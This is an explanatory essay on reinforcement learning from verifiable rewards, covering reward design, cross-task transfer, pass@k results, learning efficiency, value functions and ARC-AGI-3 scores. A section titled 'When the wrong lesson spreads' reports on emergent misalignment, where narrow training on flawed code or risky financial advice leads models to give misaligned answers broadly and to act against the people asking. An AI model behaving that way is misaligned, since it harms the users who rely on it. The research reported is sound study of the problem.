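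Suppose the reference answer is 14 and the model has written two solutions. After the first, it would answer 14 with probability 0.9 and 13 with probability 0.1. After the second, those probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The reward for answering 14 is then $(0.9^2+0.2^2)/1.1\approx0.77$, and the reward for answering 13 is $(0.1\times0.9+0.8\times0.2)/0.9\approx0.28$. In a real example from the paper, where the model had to count certain multiples of 7, the rewards were 0.752 for the correct answer 14, 0.313 for 13 and almost zero for 94.

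Xiao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, with four and eight billion parameters. These are the larger model's average scores on six tests, four in mathematics and two covering many subjects:

| Reward | Trained on general questions | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| Exact match | 49.5 | 44.7 |
| Hand-written rules | 51.7 | 51.1 |
| Separate verifier model | 51.8 | 50.3 |
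| CER | 52.3 | 50.8 |
| Average of rules and CER | 52.5 | 51.4 |

CER clearly beats exact matching. Its lead over hand-written rules is small, and it has no lead after training on mathematics, where rules detect equivalent answers well. Training the smaller model on general questions also took longer with CER, at 67.4 hours on its most accurate setting compared with 54.7 hours with rules.

CER gives partial credit to wrong answers, which may not always deserve it. Counting 13 multiples instead of 14 is probably a small slip, but a lawyer who gives a deadline as the 13th instead of the 14th may lose the case.

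CER spreads credit more usefully among the model's attempts, but it adds no new goal, which is its bigger limitation for judgement. A theorem in the paper shows that CER, averaged over all the model's answers, equals the probability of matching the reference answer exactly. In the example above, the model gives 14 with probability 0.55 and 13 with probability 0.45, and the average reward is also 0.55. CER also needs a reference answer, and a request to make a codebase easier to extend has none.

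### More varied practice

Developers can also keep the same reward and train on a wider range of problems. DéjàQ, by Röpke and colleagues, does this for school mathematics. It starts from the templates of GSM-Symbolic, Apple's set of altered arithmetic problems, and has the model rewrite them as it trains. A rewrite can change the setting, add an irrelevant sentence, or change the mathematics and the answer. DéjàQ keeps the rewritten problems that the model solves only some of the time.

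They compared this with ordinary RLVR on the original templates, using a Qwen model with seven billion parameters:

| Test | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | DéjàQ, all rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| School problems like the templates | 88.0% | 85.4% | 94.1% |
| The same with one extra clause | 77.4% | 63.4% | 83.7% |
| The same with two extra clauses | 62.6% | 51.6% | 65.5% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 68.0% | 62.6% | 69.6% |
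| Unusual problems written by GPT-5 | 86.6% | 81.6% | 89.0% |

Ordinary RLVR made the model worse on every test, and by 14 points on problems with just one more clause than those it was trained on. Röpke and colleagues think the narrow training disrupted the model's careful earlier training. The poorly chosen environment clearly did harm, though the model was small and frontier developers use far broader mixtures.

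DéjàQ avoided the harm and improved a lot on problems like the templates. On the last two tests, which least resemble its practice problems, it scored only 1.6 and 2.4 points higher than the untrained model, within the margins of error of about 4 and 3 points. Varied practice therefore preserved what the model could already do, but there is little evidence that it created skills beyond the practice material.

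Rewritten problems also contain mistakes. When the untrained model rewrote the problems, about 22% were invalid if it changed only the setting and 44% if it made all three kinds of change. Before training, keeping only problems the model sometimes solved helped to remove invalid ones. After training, this filter had the opposite effect, and the problems that seemed most useful were more likely to be invalid. Röpke and colleagues suspect that problems that are both valid and challenging are harder to invent for a stronger model, so invalid ones make up more of those the filter keeps.

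A problem that looks sound can still have a doubtful answer. In one example, fog crosses a city 72 miles wide at a speed that starts at 64 miles per 256 minutes and "decreases uniformly" to half of that. The stored answer is 384 minutes, which is right if the speed falls steadily over time. If it falls steadily with distance, the answer is about 399 minutes. A careful student would ask which was meant, but the verifier accepts only 384.

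## Whether training on one kind of task improves others

Training that doesn't reward good design would do little harm if models learned good design from practising other tasks. Researchers can measure this transfer directly in small models by training copies of the same model on different tasks.

### Separating the prompts from the reward

Comparisons between training methods usually vary both the tasks and the source of the reward. RLVR tends to use maths problems and a verifier, while training on human preferences tends to use open-ended conversation and a reward model. If preference training produces a better conversationalist, the reason could be either the conversations or the reward model.

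In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the training prompts and the source of the reward separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with four billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts each with the same optimiser. The prompts were competition maths problems, web questions on many subjects with known answers, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier or from a reward model that never saw the correct answers. The last column of the table shows how often another language model preferred the trained model's replies to a fixed set of comparison replies, adjusted for length.

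| Prompts | Reward | Maths (MATH-500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% |
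| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

The model's maths and code scores hardly depended on which kind of task it was trained on. Training on maths raised its code score by 24.4 percentage points, although the maths problems involved almost no programming, and training on chat raised it by 23.8 points. Maths training had a small advantage only on the hardest contest problems, where the model solved 14.3% after maths training and 11.7% after chat training.

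In conversation, by contrast, the gap between 29.9% and 61.2% reflects a change of both prompts and reward. On maths prompts, switching from the verifier to the reward model added only 4.4 points, probably because there is little reason to prefer one correct solution to an equation over another. On web questions the same switch added 12.7 points. With the reward model in place, moving from maths prompts to chat prompts added another 26.9. Nobody can test chat prompts with a verifier, because there is no correct answer to check. A reward model can teach qualities that a verifier doesn't measure, but only if the prompts allow answers to differ in those qualities.

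Maths practice with a verifier still raised the conversation score from 4.3% to 29.9%. Some of these gains may come from learning to answer requests at all, since a base model has only learned to continue text. When Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an eight-billion-parameter model, it solved 32.9% of the code problems before training, fewer than the smaller model, and 87.2% after maths practice. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to know less programming, so it probably learned to give its answers in the form the test expected. Formatting does not explain the gains in maths, where badly formatted answers accounted for only 1.8 points of the smaller model's errors and training mainly reduced mistakes in reasoning.

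Training on 1,000 chat prompts was enough to raise the code score to 83.5%, which also suggests that training brought out programming skill the model already had. The conversation score kept rising with more chat prompts, from 34.8% with 1,000 to 61.2% with 5,000. Training on one task can also undo gains on another. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on chat and then on maths with a verifier, its conversation score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%.

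These are small models answering a single message without reasoning at length. The judge and the reward model are both language models, so both may favor qualities that people don't. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the models in the same order but gave scores of 8.9% and 21.9%, compared with 29.9% and 61.2% from the first judge. The experiment measured whether the code passed its tests, not whether a maintainer would merge it.

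### Imitation and reinforcement under changed rules

Whether a skill transfers also depends on how the model learned it. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (imitation) with reinforcement learning. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model under one set of rules and tested it under another.

In one task the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. With a queen, a 2, a 4 and a 5, the training rule allows $10+2\times5+4$, and the new rule allows $12\times2\times(5-4)$. A model that has memorised solutions will keep writing 10 for the queen, whereas one that has learned arithmetic just needs to read the new value. In the other task the model had to follow directions through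 city streets, using compass points in training and left and right in the test.

| Task under the new rules | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Streets described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Streets shown as pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The 1.3% is the share of correct steps. Choosing at random among left, right, slightly left and slightly right would score far higher, so the model was probably still giving compass directions. Imitation seems to have taught it to ignore the instructions, which is a serious fault but a different one from being unable to navigate.

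The study's title overstates its results. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the card game by only about 3 points, and the model still failed at least 85% of the time. The model also needed a first round of imitation to make its output format stable. During reinforcement learning, it could revise an answer after feedback from the verifier, so imitation and reinforcement learning differed in more than how the model learned.

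Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether training a model in one subject improves its performance in others. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on maths, once to imitate a larger model's correct solutions and once with reinforcement learning on the same problems.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
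| Contest maths (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

Both methods made the model much better at maths, but imitation damaged several of its other skills. A test on contest maths alone would not have shown the damage. Huan and colleagues found the same general pattern in more than 20 other open models.

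They also proposed a transferability index, which divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the gain in maths. The index is easy to misread, and the individual scores are more informative. A version trained to imitate shorter solutions scored 741.5% on other reasoning tasks, compared with 79.6% for one trained with reinforcement learning. The first version's index was so high because it had improved little at maths and a lot on one planning test, where it started from a very low score.

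A likely reason for the difference is that imitation trains the model to copy the teacher's style in every token of the solution, including habits that have nothing to do with the mathematics. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own attempts, so training mostly changes how often it does things it might have done anyway. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a built-in resistance to memorising and forgetting.

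Measurements inside the model only partly support this explanation. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's output probabilities less than imitation did. It also shifted the model's internal representations less on maths problems (8.5 against 19.2 on their measure). But on tasks that need little reasoning, where imitation did the most harm, the shifts were almost equal (36.9 and 38.2).

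Imitation can nevertheless be the better choice. It accounted for most of the improvement in NVIDIA's smaller model for programming contests, and *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) cites work in which small models learned to reason better from imitating a strong teacher than from reinforcement learning. A teacher can show solutions the model would never have found on its own.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

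A higher score after reinforcement learning could mean that the model can solve new problems, or that it more reliably solves problems it already solved occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these by giving models many attempts at each problem. If training adds abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model (the same model before reinforcement learning) fails even in hundreds of attempts.

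They found the reverse in maths, code and visual reasoning. Trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

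Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while lowering its average chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem on 30% of its attempts and another on 1%. After training, it solves the first on 90% and the second on 0.01%. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to about 45%. But its chance of solving the second problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from 92% to 2.5%, so its average pass@256 across the two problems falls from 96% to 51%.

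Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that RLVR made existing lines of reasoning more frequent without adding new ones, whereas imitating a stronger model expanded what a model could solve. The researchers also read one base model's answers to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not explain the base models' results.

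The statistical evidence that the curves cross is less secure. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that estimates for neighbouring numbers of attempts reuse the same answers, so separate error bars cannot establish a crossing. Yang required evidence that the trained model was ahead with few attempts and behind with many. Only one of nine publicly available trained models met this standard at the usual limits on answer length, and only narrowly. None met it after Yang corrected for the number of models tested.

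The limit on answer length distorts the comparison between base and trained models. One base model hit an 8,000-token limit on 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for a trained version. Yang therefore raised the limit to about 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 fresh competition problems. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters still eventually fell behind their base model, but two with seven billion did not fall behind theirs within 128 attempts.

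Where the deficit was real, it came from a few problems. The small base model had solved each of two contest problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one of the models solved the first problem 105 times and never solved the second. Training helped with hard problems on average, but on 2 to 3% of the problems that the base model could sometimes solve, the trained model kept returning the same wrong answer. Giving it up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to start from usually did not help. GPT-6.2 Astra's dozen or so persistent errors on Humanity's First Exam look similar, though they may have a different cause.

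Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in pass@256 can hide real progress. Training typically uses eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the model's success rate is probably around one in eight, so the model is almost certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can crowd out other solutions. In their experiment with a seven-billion-parameter model, single-attempt success rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

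After training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests. But failing 256 times is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds on 0.3% of attempts still has a 46% chance of failing all 256.

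In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence of a new ability. They adapted Manufactoria, a puzzle game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for it that no model could have seen. Before training, a four-billion-parameter model solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, so its average success rate was almost certainly below 0.03%. After training, it solved all 100.

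Ordinary RLVR failed on these puzzles because every attempt scored zero, so the model had nothing to learn from. Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This raised the share of complete solutions only slightly, but enough for training to continue with the usual all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

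The method did not work on a harder family of puzzles, which involved finding a sequence of colours. Practising other puzzles first helped only if they had a similar structure. Puzzles about matching colour patterns prepared the model, but equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary numbers did not.

Sun and colleagues then tested how far such learning carries over, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained the model on separate features, such as moving boxes and gravity, and gave it new problems:

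| New problems | Correct programs after training |
|---|---|
| Slightly harder | 50–75% |
| Moderately harder | 15–50% |
| Much harder | Under 10% |
| Two practised features combined | 60–70% |
| A new kind of motion, such as a perfectly repeating path | Near 0% |

The model could extend and combine what it had practised, but could not solve a problem that needed a different idea. Even to combine skills, a model may first need examples of how to do so. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen worked examples of two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts through reinforcement learning. Without those examples it made no progress, although it could do each part separately. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly found that reinforcement learning produced new abilities only when pretraining had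 left room for improvement and the practice tasks were difficult but within the model's reach.

RLVR can therefore add abilities, but in many ordinary training runs it mainly makes existing ones more reliable. This evidence comes from models far smaller than those that proved open conjectures in 2026, and we cannot tell from the proofs which stage of training made them possible.

### From office work to code

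*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer in a larger model that acts as an agent. The 122-billion-parameter model trained on 363 long office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web pages, none of which was a software-engineering task. It first imitated successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, and then practised the same tasks by reinforcement learning.

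The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software issues, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. The way it worked changed more than its scores. Across 731 software issues, it wrote or ran a formal test in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines per issue, down from 416. It also spent less time looking up the same information again.

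One case closely resembles the `normalise_email` example. Before training, the model found a project's existing functions for selecting data fields but wrote its own version of the logic, which changed how the program treated missing objects. After training, it passed the data through the existing functions. Small patches aren't always better, but maintainers do ask contributors to reuse a project's functions and test their changes, and here the model got better at both without any practice on code.

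The cause is harder to establish because the experiment did not separate the two stages of training. The model may have picked up habits by imitating its teacher, Kimi K2.6, which can also write code. The reward also gave minor credit for using several tools when an attempt scored badly. The increase of 5.8 points means about 42 more issues solved, which is probably too many to be luck, but another training run might have given a different result. The researchers work at Surge AI, which builds such training environments and has an interest in showing that they are useful. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), also based on Surge's environments, reports that training another model on customer support raised its scores on three outside tests by 4.5 to 7.4 points.

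Other studies of agents are less encouraging. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that reinforcement learning in one environment greatly improved performance there but often reduced it in others. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, preserved other skills better than training in a simulated online shop, even though the shop was more realistic. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to plan well in familiar domains but produced no valid plan for any of 500 problems from two new domains. It wrote the steps correctly and rarely broke the rules, but went in circles without reaching the goal.

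*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) offers an explanation that fits many of these results: pretraining and imitation supply specific skills, such as how to use a command, while reinforcement learning mainly shapes more general behaviour, such as which skill to use and when. A habit of checking one's work is useful in both spreadsheets and codebases, whereas knowledge of a company's refund policy is useful only in that company. If this is right, practice should transfer best when the model already has the specific skills the new task needs. The small planning model may have lacked them.

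### When the wrong lesson spreads

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, can also make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Betley and colleagues found this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced it by training a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial material. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

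A model can learn different lessons from the same training examples. Suppose the examples advise people to put their whole pension into one company's shares. The model could learn to recommend shares, to give careless advice on any subject, or to act against the interests of whoever is asking. Only the first lesson is confined to finance. The word "altogether" created the same kind of ambiguity in school arithmetic, but there the model learned a rule that was too narrow, whereas here it learns one that is too broad.

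A model's earlier training seems to influence which later lessons spread to other tasks. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow training produced misalignment that was broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activity on a question before this training helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards.

Training on one task may also improve others through shared internal features. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) identified features in trained models that seemed to transfer improvements between tasks. Switching these features off made the models worse on selected questions in logic and everyday physics, subjects the researchers had not used to find the features. Strengthening the same features in the base models improved their performance.

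Saying that models "generalise badly" therefore leaves out which lessons generalise. Training a model on bad financial advice can change its behaviour in almost every context, while training it on thousands of maths problems teaches it only part of what makes a good reply. In programming, training on clean patches could teach a model to keep functions short or to consider the next person who has to change the code. Only the second lesson would help it write a clear design document, but a test that counts lines wouldn't show which one it had learned.

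### Why scores rise together

Controlled experiments suggest that training on one kind of task improves others only some of the time, yet frontier models tend to improve on many tests at once. Epoch AI's capability index combines results from 39 benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single dimension, which it calls general capability, dominates the scores. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a model that ranks highly in one subject usually ranks highly in others.

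"Claudiness", named after Anthropic's Claude models, is the main pattern that remains after the common factor is removed. A personal blog post, chrisg777's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, loosely describes it as being good at code and bad at everything else. Even if that description is imprecise, a strength shared by one company's models suggests that developers' choices affect which skills improve.

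The common factor looks like evidence of transfer, but it would appear without any. Suppose model $m$ has scores on tests $A$ and $B$ of

$$x_{mA}=c_m+a_m,\qquad x_{mB}=c_m+b_m,$$

where $c_m$ is whatever raises both scores, and $a_m$ and $b_m$ are independent strengths on each test with the same variance. The correlation between the two scores is then

$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(c)}{\operatorname{Var}(c)+\operatorname{Var}(a)}.$$

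A correlation of 0.73 requires the variance of $c$ to be about 2.7 times that of $a$. The shared part $c$ could be a general skill, so that practice in one subject improves all the others, but it could equally be the developer's budget. If a company doubles its spending on both maths and legal practice, both scores rise even if practice in one subject doesn't improve the other.

Comparing models released in different years inflates the correlation further. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task. If comparing only models from the same year cut the variance of $c$ to a quarter of its original value, the correlation in this example would fall from 0.73 to about 0.40, with no change in how the models learn.

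The scale has a similar problem. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch AI's index to IQ because, in both, the statistical model's assumptions determine how far apart the scores are. The index can show that one language model generally outperforms another, but equal increases in score don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability.

Researchers can separate transfer from broad training by leaving one kind of task out of training and checking whether the model improves at it anyway. Yin et al. and Mehta et al. did this, but outsiders can't do it for frontier models without knowing what the developers trained on. They can only look at skills that developers are likely to have neglected, such as the unusual machine learning tasks in WeirdML V2, where progress has not accelerated, or taste in GPT-5.5's code. Neither case rules out transfer, but both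 suggest that a high general score can hide a specific weakness.

### Whether breadth will be enough

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a February 2026 interview with Patel that reinforcement learning will generalise once it is broad enough, as pretraining did. GPT-1, an early language model from OpenAI, learned from a fairly narrow collection of mostly literary text and did not generalise well to other kinds. Models began to generalise when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a wide range of web pages. Amodei sees the same pattern beginning in reinforcement learning, which started with simple tasks such as maths competitions and is now expanding to others.

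The analogy is plausible, and the results from office tasks support it. But breadth took much less work to achieve in pretraining, because the web pages already existed, whereas developers have to build each training environment.

The kind of breadth also matters. Yin and colleagues compared their models with General-Reasoner-4B, whose developers trained it with a verifier on 230,000 questions from many subjects. It scored 30.3% on conversation, almost the same as the model that had practised only 5,000 maths problems. Adding subjects made little difference while the reward still depended only on the final answer. If Amodei is right, the training environments probably need to reward many qualities as well as cover many topics.

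Sutskever, who compared models to the student with 10,000 hours of practice, doubts that more practice of the current kind will solve the problem. On this view, new training environments improve the skills they cover and similar ones, but models still show the same weakness on unfamiliar tasks. The bouncing-ball experiment fits this view well because the model combined practised features but failed when it needed a new idea. But the model was small and had a narrow range of practice, so Amodei could reply that it resembles GPT-1.

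A developer could test the two views by training copies of a model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, then testing all the copies on the same kinds of task that none had practised. If Amodei is right, performance on the unpractised tasks should keep rising as the range of practice widens, whereas if Sutskever is right, it should rise mainly on tasks that resemble the new practice. The test would be most useful if some of the unpractised tasks called for judgement, because progress on other tasks that a program can score would not show whether judgement had improved.

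Developers could also try to cover so many tasks that transfer hardly matters, but many requests are individually rare. Suppose there are a million kinds of request, and the second most common kind comes up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Environments for the 1,000 most common kinds would cover 52% of all requests, and environments for the 10,000 most common would cover only 68%. For the remaining third, a model would have to apply what it learned elsewhere or work out the task from whatever examples and corrections the user provides.

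## Learning from little experience and on the job

People usually learn an unfamiliar task at work from a few examples and corrections. Sutskever and Patel both think people are much better at this than models. The simplest evidence for their view is that people need far less language to learn from than models do.

By early adolescence, a child has heard or read on the order of 100 million words. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or roughly 270,000 times as many as the child has heard or read.

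### What the word count leaves out

Children learn from much more than words. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. At that rate, one eye would deliver around 300 trillion bytes by the age of 13, roughly twice the size of Qwen3's training text. Most of this is repetitive, but children also learn by picking things up, dropping them and asking what they are called.

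Children also start with a brain that evolution has shaped, whereas a model starts from random numbers. The human genome would fit into less than a gigabyte, so it can't contain much detailed knowledge, but it could specify a good way of learning. Sutskever similarly suggested in the interview with Patel that evolution may have given people a small amount of the most useful information possible.

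The comparison also leaves out what each learner ends up knowing. Qwen3's training text covered 119 languages, along with law, chemistry and programming, which is far more than any 13-year-old knows. It would be fairer to ask how much text a model needs to learn what a child knows. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train small models on 100 million words or fewer, and the best of these models do well on tests of grammar. They know far less about the world than a child does, but they have only read about it and never seen it.

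Sutskever accepts that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model, but he says teenagers understand what they know more deeply and don't make the mistakes that models make.

### The argument from mathematics and programming

A teenager can learn to drive in about 10 hours. Sutskever does not consider this good evidence that people have a better learning method than models, because driving relies on vision and movement, which evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve. He recalls that at five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive. Our distant ancestors did no mathematics or programming, so he argues that if people learn these quickly and reliably too, they probably have a better general method of learning and not just useful inherited knowledge.

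The argument is weaker than it looks, because people invented mathematical notation and programming languages and kept the versions that others could learn. Teachers have had centuries to work out a good order for lessons. The brain may also be reusing older abilities, such as following a sequence of steps or keeping track of several objects. Most people are not very reliable at mathematics, even after a decade of lessons.

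Counting practice problems supports Sutskever more directly. Someone who spends 10,000 hours on programming contests, at two hours a problem, works through 5,000 problems. After pretraining, NVIDIA's smaller contest model learned to imitate 1.2 million worked solutions. But the best models now beat every human contestant, so part of this extra practice produced extra skill. To compare efficiency, researchers would have to measure how much practice a model needs to reach a particular person's level.

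Small networks can sometimes learn from very little data. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that was trained from scratch in an hour and a half on about 1,000 of Chollet's original puzzles and solved 44% of the test puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. ARC Prize describes a prize-winning entry, CompressARC, that trains on one puzzle at a time, without pretraining, and solves about 20 to 34%. People find most of these puzzles easy, so a large gap remains between these networks and people. The designers also built in some useful assumptions, such as the two-dimensional layout of the grid, much as evolution may have done for people.

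Sutskever has ideas about what the better method might be but declined to discuss them. He also said the explanation may instead be that human neurons do more computation than we think.

### Feedback before the task ends

One thing people may have that models lack is a good sense of how things are going. A learner driver who drifts towards the kerb knows at once that something is wrong. In reinforcement learning, a value function provides this sense by estimating the final score partway through a task. A chess player who carelessly loses a piece knows the move was bad without finishing the game.

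Suppose a model has to speed up a report that takes an hour to run. It spends 100 steps measuring the program and finds a slow database query. It then decides to rewrite the whole report in another language instead of fixing the query. At step 400 it discovers that the new language lacks a library it needs. It continues until step 1,000 and ends with a report that doesn't work.

If the model normally succeeds half the time, a score of 0 at the end is 0.5 below average, and training discourages all 1,000 steps equally, including the useful measurements. A value function might instead estimate the chance of success like this:

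| Point in the task | Estimated chance of success | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | |
| Step 100, slow query found | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Step 400, library missing | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Step 1,000, report fails | 0 | −0.1 |

Training can now encourage the measurements and discourage the rewrite. It could also stop the attempt at step 400 and save the other 600 steps. With $V_k$ for the estimate at checkpoint $k$, $R$ for the final score and $V_K=R$ at the end, the changes always add up to the same total:

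$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(V_{k+1}-V_k)=R-V_0.$$

Here both sides are −0.5. The value function therefore shares out the blame more accurately without changing the amount of it.

The model could learn the same lesson from final scores alone, but it would take longer. Suppose attempts that begin with measurements succeed 60% of the time and other attempts 40%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 95 attempts of each kind. This fits Sutskever's view that anything a value function can do can be done without one, only more slowly.

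However, the estimates have to be accurate. Patel pointed out that programmers often start with a wrong idea, then go back and change something, so it may be hard to tell midway through an attempt how it will end. An inaccurate value function could penalize a detour that was about to lead to a solution. Sutskever replied that predicting the outcome might be difficult but that deep learning could do it.

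### The patient who could not decide

Sutskever connected value functions with emotion through a case he remembered reading about, in which a man stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

Sutskever did not name the source, but the case closely resembles that of a patient whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio called Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Surgeons had removed a tumour and some damaged tissue from the front of Elliot's brain. Afterwards he still scored well on tests of intelligence and memory, but at work he could spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, size or relevance. He lost his job, went into business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. Damasio noticed that Elliot described all this without distress.

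When researchers gave Elliot imaginary social problems, he could list the options and predict the consequences of each, but said he still wouldn't know what to do. Damasio proposed that feelings normally mark some options as good or bad before a person has finished reasoning about them. Without those marks, every way of sorting the documents seems equally worth considering.

Elliot's case shows that people, too, can pass tests and still lack practical judgement. It is weaker evidence that emotion works as a value function, because the operation may have damaged feeling and decision-making separately. Later work also suggests that patients like Elliot may instead have trouble abandoning a choice that started well. Damasio's colleagues had found that such patients kept choosing cards from decks with large early wins and larger later losses. When Fellows and Farah (2005) reordered the cards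 so that the losses came early, patients with similar damage did about as well as healthy people.

Elliot had also acquired good judgement before his illness and then lost the ability to use it, whereas a value function in reinforcement learning mainly helps a model acquire skills. His case therefore gives developers some reason to let a model use value estimates when it makes decisions, but does little to explain why models need so much training.

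### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, built a benchmark to compare how much experience people and models need. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but is not told what the keys do or how to win. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowing that green means "go" does not help. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

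Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level at the first attempt. For each level, the human baseline $h$ is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model that takes $a$ actions scores

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

apart from a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline. If people needed 20 actions and the model needed 40, it scores 25%. Thinking is free, since only actions that affect the game count. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, a player who completes the first three at human speed and then gets stuck scores $(1+2+3)/15=40\%$.

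A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is better than an average human performance, because each level's baseline excludes people who gave up on that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%.

The ARC Prize Foundation keeps 110 of the games private and tests commercial models on 55 of them. It now reports a score for each of two set-ups. In the standard one, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the software summarises the conversation when it gets too long. The launch scores come from the ARC-AGI-3 paper, and the later ones from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI, The Decoder, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026),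 in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
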